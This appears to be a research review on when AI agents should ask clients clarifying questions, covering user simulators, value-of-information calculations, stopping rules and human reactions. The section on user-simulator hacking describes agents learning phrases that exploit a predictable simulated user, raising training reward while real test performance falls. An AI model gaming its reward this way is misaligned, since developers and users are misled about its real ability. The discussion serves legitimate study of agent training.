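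Training with a role-played user can help, since people in the CollabLLM study preferred the assistant trained that way. Suh and colleagues also rewarded the quality of replies in general, so their results don't show whether a realistic simulator teaches an assistant to ask better questions. The gains from realism may be largest in open-ended work. On WildBench, a test made from real users' requests, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did much better than the other in creative writing and editing, but there was no clear difference in maths or coding.

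### When an agent learns to exploit the simulator

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) describes a more specific risk called user-simulator hacking, in which an agent can learn phrases that draw extra hints or favourable replies from a particular simulator. Suppose the simulated client in the valuation example lists everything she knows whenever the analyst writes "Before I start, let me confirm my understanding". Training would reinforce that sentence because it reliably leads to a better memo, even though a real client might just reply "Yes, go ahead".

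Zeng and colleagues trained agents on customer service and administrative tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user. The reward depended on whether the agent had made the right changes to a database. The agent therefore couldn't earn a reward just by sounding helpful, but it could still earn one by getting the information it needed in a way that wouldn't work with people.

One experiment compared two simulator temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies. At 0.1, the simulator gives nearly the same reply each time it faces the same situation, while at 1.0 its replies vary much more. The agent's training reward rose faster and higher with the low-temperature simulator, but its results on τ²-bench, a separate customer service test, got worse. The agent trained at the higher temperature maintained its test performance.

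This is good evidence that the agent had adapted too closely to a predictable user, although we can't tell from the scores alone which phrases or habits it had learned. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the wrong agent. In the study's main tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 also simulated the users on τ²-bench, so those tests don't show whether even the more robust agent could deal with real people.

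### Can better prompts or scripts close the gap?

Raising the temperature makes a simulator less predictable, but not necessarily more like a person. Another simple fix is to describe realistic behaviour in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using what they had learned about real customers. Its messages became more human in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from the rates it achieved with people. The experiment was small, but it suggests that correcting one habit can make others worse.

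Suh and colleagues had more success with their role-played user. In one version, they started each conversation with a real person's message. In another, they gave the simulator a personality, such as an impatient one. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the basic role-played user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. The rate rose to 59.9% with real opening messages and 61.3% with personalities. With the fine-tuned simulator, it was 68.4%.

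Role-playing with a larger model brought no significant further gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the rate to 75.0%. Although people wrote the WildBench requests, language models judged the replies. The study with participants included only the basic role-played user and the original fine-tuned simulator.

Scripted replies are consistent, but not necessarily realistic. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the simulated user answers even a vague question with the exact text that the researchers removed from the request. *FDE-Gym*'s scripted stakeholders can be mistaken or impatient, but anyone writing such scripts still has to decide how often real clients behave that way.

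### Training a model to be a difficult user

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to play users. The models first learned from 21.2 million examples to predict people's next messages. They then learned from 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported why they wrote their messages and what they thought of the replies. From these reports, the models learned to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message.

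In the last stage, reinforcement learning taught the simulators 13 behaviours that GPT-5.6 had identified in the same conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress, contradicting an earlier statement and refusing to answer a clarifying question. The simulators practised these in customer support conversations, for a reward of

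r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

where e is how well the behaviour came across, p is its timing, n is how natural it seemed and c is its consistency with the facts of the case. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a simulator that ignored the facts but did everything else perfectly would still earn 0.9. This could be a problem in professional tasks, where invented facts can ruin an otherwise good test, as some did in *PersonaCUABench*.

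On τ-bench, simulating users with the larger MIMESIS model brought the agent's success rates closer to those with human users than simulating them with the leading general models did. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the gap averaged about 7 percentage points with MIMESIS and 19 with GPT-5.5. MIMESIS was no better at imitating people's communication style, scoring 51.8 compared with GPT-5.5's 55.2.

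The comparison of success rates may be flawed, however. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues obtained with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused those results, a GPT-5.5 agent might succeed with people more than 63.6% of the time, and the general models might be more realistic than they seem.

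Phan and colleagues also trained agents with MIMESIS and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. These agents averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and did better with all nine. The average rose to 31.1 when another model used the simulator's private thoughts to write coaching notes during training. The consistent gains suggest that the agents hadn't just learned to handle MIMESIS. But all nine simulators were language models, and the agents may have learned to handle traits that the simulators share and people don't.

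Of these methods, only fine-tuning on real messages has been tested directly by having people use the resulting assistant. For CalOp and MIMESIS, the human evidence is a comparison of the simulator with recorded conversations and results.

### What professional clients would add

None of these experiments tested the politics of a client's organisation. The operators in Ask2Decide had no reason to hide anything, and the τ-bench customers represented only themselves. In the valuation example, the managing partner might want to hide from the analyst that the retiring partner is leaving after a dispute, or she might prefer a low valuation because she is one of the buyers. Either motive could lead her to answer a clear question misleadingly. A simulator calibrated to people with no stake in the result would have no examples of such answers to learn from.

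Expertise is also largely missing. The Ask2Decide participants received a few notes containing the relevant facts, whereas a real dispatcher would have to recall them from experience. An expert can also notice that a question rests on a wrong assumption and explain the real problem. This could make real experts more helpful than the participants, so simulated clients may not always be more helpful than real professional ones.

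The experiments also provide little evidence about clients who change their minds. The notes in Ask2Decide stayed fixed, and the τ-bench customers had written goals. MIMESIS learns to add requirements late, but from conversations with chatbots, where little may depend on the answer. The participants in Suh and colleagues' writing study came closest to real clients in this respect, because they could discover what they wanted as they read each reply. But they chose between short pieces on topics from a list, and no colleague or customer was waiting for the result.

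Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people play the client in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds. For converted tasks, the professionals who supplied the original work might be best suited to this role, because they know the field and many will remember what the client said about the drafts.

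## When is asking worth its cost, and when is a one-shot task enough?

An agent should ask a question when the answer will probably improve the work enough to justify interrupting the client. A one-shot task is enough when the files contain all the information that matters, or when a wrong guess would cause the client less trouble than an interruption.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the managing partner in the valuation example is available and always answers truthfully. A perfect valuation scores 1, and each question subtracts 0.05 for her time and the delay. An agent that asks whether she wants the whole company or the stake valued will value the right thing and score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent that always values the whole company averages 0.60, so asking is much better.

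Under partial credit, a wrong reading still scores 0.8 and guessing averages 0.92, only 0.03 less than asking. If the penalty for asking were 0.10, asking would score 0.90 and the agent should guess.

More generally, let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the marks it loses if the guess is wrong, and c the penalty for asking, in marks. A truthful answer is worth (1 − p) × L, and the agent should ask if this exceeds c. In the example, the answer is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 under all-or-nothing grading and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 under partial credit.

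The table also includes a client who gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and a case in which the agent sends the retiring partner a binding offer based on its valuation. Each question carries a penalty of 0.05.

| What a wrong reading earns | Guess | Ask a truthful client | Ask a client who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all-or-nothing) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 (partial credit) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
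| −4 (a binding offer goes out) | −1.00 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Under partial credit, asking is worthwhile only if the client is right more than 85% of the time. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* contradicted the task in 9% of their answers, so asking users like them would barely be worthwhile under this scoring.

With the binding offer, guessing is worse than sending nothing, which earns 0. Even after the less reliable client has answered, a perfect second check before sending the offer would be worth up to 0.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns about cases like this, where an agent acts too early on an ambiguous request and can't undo the mistake.

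The stakes also determine how sure an agent should be before it guesses. At a cost of 0.05, it should be at least 75% sure under partial credit, 95% under all-or-nothing grading and 99% before sending the offer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore argue against giving agents one fixed confidence threshold. They extend the calculation to questions with several possible answers:

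value of a question = average, over possible answers, of the best expected score after that answer − the best expected score now

In one method, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, imagines the possible replies to a question and re-estimates the probabilities after each reply. The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and shopping. A correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, so the same uncertainty justified more questions in the medical task. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

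Dong and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable. That restriction would exclude the analyst's best opening question, "What do the partners have to decide?"

The method also depends on the model's estimates. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted it for customer service in *Ask Less, Ask Better* and found that it didn't reduce the burden on users. But their version estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the result, and even a very informative answer may not change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports more success with fewer questions when an agent estimates the improvement in the result instead.

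### Knowing when to stop asking

The calculation so far covers one question, but an agent has to decide again after every answer. Dai and colleagues describe the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions made without seeing the full situation. The agent sees only the conversation, not the user's real task or how much of it the user has expressed so far. At each turn, it writes a reply and chooses whether to continue the conversation or start the work.

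In their tests, the agent also ranks 15 descriptions of the task, one of which is right. Its score is

1.5 × rank score − 0.02 × number of turns

where the rank score is 1 if the right description comes first and 0 if it comes last. Moving the right description up one place adds about 0.107, enough to pay for five turns. Asking is therefore cheap, but GPT-5.4 averaged only one to two and a half turns in shopping, coding and professional work, and put the right description first only 13–25% of the time.

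Longer conversations didn't reliably help. Qwen3.5-9B's conversations averaged six to nine turns, but it scored 0.60 on the GDPval tasks, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5.4. Each model stopped at about the same point in all three kinds of work, which suggests a fixed tendency more than an estimate of what another question would add.

CaRT, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains a model to make that judgement. They start with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and look for an exchange that sharply improves a separate model's chance of making the right diagnosis. They then replace that exchange with a less useful one that leaves the chance below 30%. The original conversation becomes an example of when to stop, and the altered one an example of when to continue. Since the two differ in only one exchange, the model can't learn to tell them apart by length. Each training example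 also includes a written reason for the decision.

The CaRT model, which has 3 billion parameters, stopped asking questions at better moments than an untrained copy or one trained on ordinary examples. On 200 skin cases unlike those in training, CaRT did better than a rule of always asking a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin than on familiar cases. The other two models did worse than that rule. A different model wrote the questions, so the experiment tests only the decision to stop.

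Converted tasks could supply similar pairs of conversations. The two would be identical except that the client mentions the buy-out in one and the room booked for the meeting in the other. The analyst knows enough to start only in the first. But the method needs a known right answer, so it can't teach an agent when to stop questioning a client who hasn't yet decided what she wants.

### How people react to being asked

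People tend to like assistants that ask relevant questions, but they may then check the work less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement in the written brief.

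The people who answered questions were more satisfied than those who did not (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt better understood, and few found the questions much effort. But they spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the flawed ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%), though they also accepted more of the sound ones.

Participants were most likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the flaw was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for flaws elsewhere). For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to fit the lock themselves, then recommend one they could fit but that would arrive a week too late. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of seeing one's preference followed, and participants didn't have to live with the flat or lock they chose.

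This side effect should be counted against asking. Suppose one valuation in five contains an unrelated error that causes a loss of 0.5 if the client misses it. If asking makes her miss 13 percentage points more of these errors, the expected extra loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.013. That is small compared with the 0.4 that the answer is worth under all-or-nothing grading, but not compared with 0.08.

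Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. In 73.6% of their clear judgements, they found the conversation with the less worthwhile questions more tiring. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, but participants in Sun and colleagues' study, who had to answer the questions themselves, also complained about generic ones.

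### The case for leaving the client out

Good professionals learn a great deal from the file. In the DAYJOB task with two borrowing rates, an analyst who asked which was current would waste a colleague's time, because the later chat message shows which rate is current. A one-shot task is a fair test of the skill of finding such answers in the file, and an agent that could always ask might never develop it.

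Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate how long an agent should keep looking. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

p·α·(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p·(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 21% after one failed search and 14% after two. The agent should therefore often search before it asks, especially if an interruption would be a large burden on the client.

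Supervisors also delegate work so they can do something else. Wang and colleagues consider one person who oversees several agents. If one agent asks a question it could have answered itself, another may wait longer for an answer it needs. They cite OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose customer-service agents can refer fewer cases to people when staff are short.

One-shot tasks are also easier to repeat, and every model gets the same information. Simulated clients make results less reliable and can ruin work that would have succeeded, as when *PersonaCUABench* forced GPT-6 Astra to ask about requests that were already complete. Some jobs can be specified in full. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. A short statement covers every input, so the model has nothing to ask if only the arithmetic matters.

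These are good reasons to keep many one-shot tasks, but they don't apply when only the client has the information. If the folder has nothing about the buy-out, the odds stay at 60 to 40 however long the agent reads. Adding agents to review the work doesn't help either, because reviewers with the same materials miss the same things, as Krentsel and colleagues point out. A model of the client trained on her past decisions could match every one of them and still be wrong about this one.

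The agents Zhang and colleagues tested also asked too little about what mattered. On shopping tasks with an average of seven unstated requirements, even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of those requirements.

Even when the supervisor is busy, it is sometimes better for the agent to ask early. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that an agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner than one with none, because it can keep working while it waits. In one of their examples, a single extra step of independent work makes it best to ask immediately, which raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. They conclude that we shouldn't judge agents solely by how rarely they ask. Their model assumes that answers are always correct and that the agent knows its chances of finding the information, so it shows that other work can favor asking sooner but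 doesn't provide a usable schedule for questions.

### Stated assumptions and other substitutes

An agent can state its assumption and continue, for example by valuing the whole company and saying so at the top of the memo. Suppose that a client who wanted the stake notices 80% of the time and sends the memo back, and that the delay lowers the score by 0.2. Under all-or-nothing grading, the average score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.856. That is far better than the 0.60 from guessing silently. It is worse than the 0.95 from asking a question that lowers the score by 0.05, but better than asking one that lowers it by more than about 0.14.

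Most of this gain comes from the client's chance to send the memo back. In a one-shot task nobody sends it back, so the statement doesn't raise the score unless the rubric gives credit for it. The statement also has to be easy to see. Zheng and colleagues suggest marking which conclusions rest on assumptions, though they didn't test this.

Offering alternatives works when there are few of them. The analyst can value both the company and the stake, since most of the work is the same. The client may also find it easier to choose between two figures than to answer an abstract question. But three independent choices with two options each would mean producing and reading eight versions.

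Grouping questions into one message reduces interruptions. Wang and colleagues apply one penalty for notifying a person and another for the time the person spends answering. If the penalty is 0.04 per notification and 0.01 per answer, five separate questions add up to 0.25, while five in one message add up to 0.09. However, the first answer might have made the other four questions unnecessary. A group of questions is also harder to answer than a single one, and the automatic judge that Zhang and colleagues used gives lower scores to messages that group them.

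The agent can also stick to reversible work until somebody replies. It can correct the accounts, subtract the debt and rebuild the forecast, all of which it needs for either valuation, but leave the offer unsent. If it finds the answer in the meantime, it can withdraw the question. For software, Krentsel and colleagues similarly recommend releasing changes to a few users first, having a tested way to reverse them, and giving more human attention to those that are hard to undo.

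Many people question the client as they work, but current models may handle this badly. In SWE-Clar, two small models did much worse when they could keep questioning the client while they wrote the code. DAYJOB's set-up would not allow questions during the work.

### Which tasks need somebody to answer, and at what price

A task designer can apply the same rule to each gap in a request. The task can stay one-shot if a careful reader could fill the gap from the files, or if several readings are acceptable and the rubric accepts them all and rewards a clear statement of the choice. If the files don't fill the gap and a wrong reading would spoil the work, the designer should either complete the request or supply someone who can answer questions. Completing the request takes less work, but then an agent can't learn to ask from the task.

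Running agents on a task with and without the missing detail helps to identify when an agent should be able to ask. *LHAW* classifies missing details this way, and those it finds outcome-critical are the strongest candidates for a respondent. A scripted client is probably enough when the missing detail is a fact. If the client forms a preference only after seeing a draft, the respondent has to read drafts, and if the task involves a binding offer, the respondent needs the authority to approve it.

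The charge for a question should reflect the value of the client's time relative to the value of the job. Suppose the valuation is worth £5,000 and the managing partner's time is worth £200 an hour. A question that takes her five minutes costs about £17, or 0.003 of the job. A charge of 0.05 would equal £250, or an hour and a quarter of her time. Many questions on large professional jobs should therefore carry a very small charge, unless they hold up the work or go to someone whose time is scarce. *FDE-Gym*'s charges for contacting stakeholders work out at roughly 0.01 per question for the best agents.

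The designer also has to check the penalty for asking against the rubric. If a wrong reading loses only 0.2, as under partial credit, any penalty above 0.08 makes guessing the better policy, and training will reinforce it. If the client would throw away a memo based on a wrong reading, the rubric should deduct far more than a fifth of the marks. Questions the files already answer should carry a larger penalty than those only the client can answer, and confirmations the employer requires should carry none, as in the scoring Zhang and colleagues use.

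A limit on the number of questions is simpler, but it can prevent useful ones. In customer service, Zhang and colleagues found that agents limited to three questions kept 94% of the reward they earned with no limit. Much of that reward didn't depend on asking, however, and the agents kept only 80% of the gain from asking with three questions and 49% with one. The agents that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions and the others with one, so a single limit for every model would hold back those that ask well.

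An agent can take the burden of a question into account only if it knows about that burden. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently with waiting and busy users, which shows that a model can already respond to a description of the client's availability. A designer could vary the penalty for asking from task to task and state it in the prompt, so that training rewards the agent for asking more questions when the client is on hand than when the client is between meetings.
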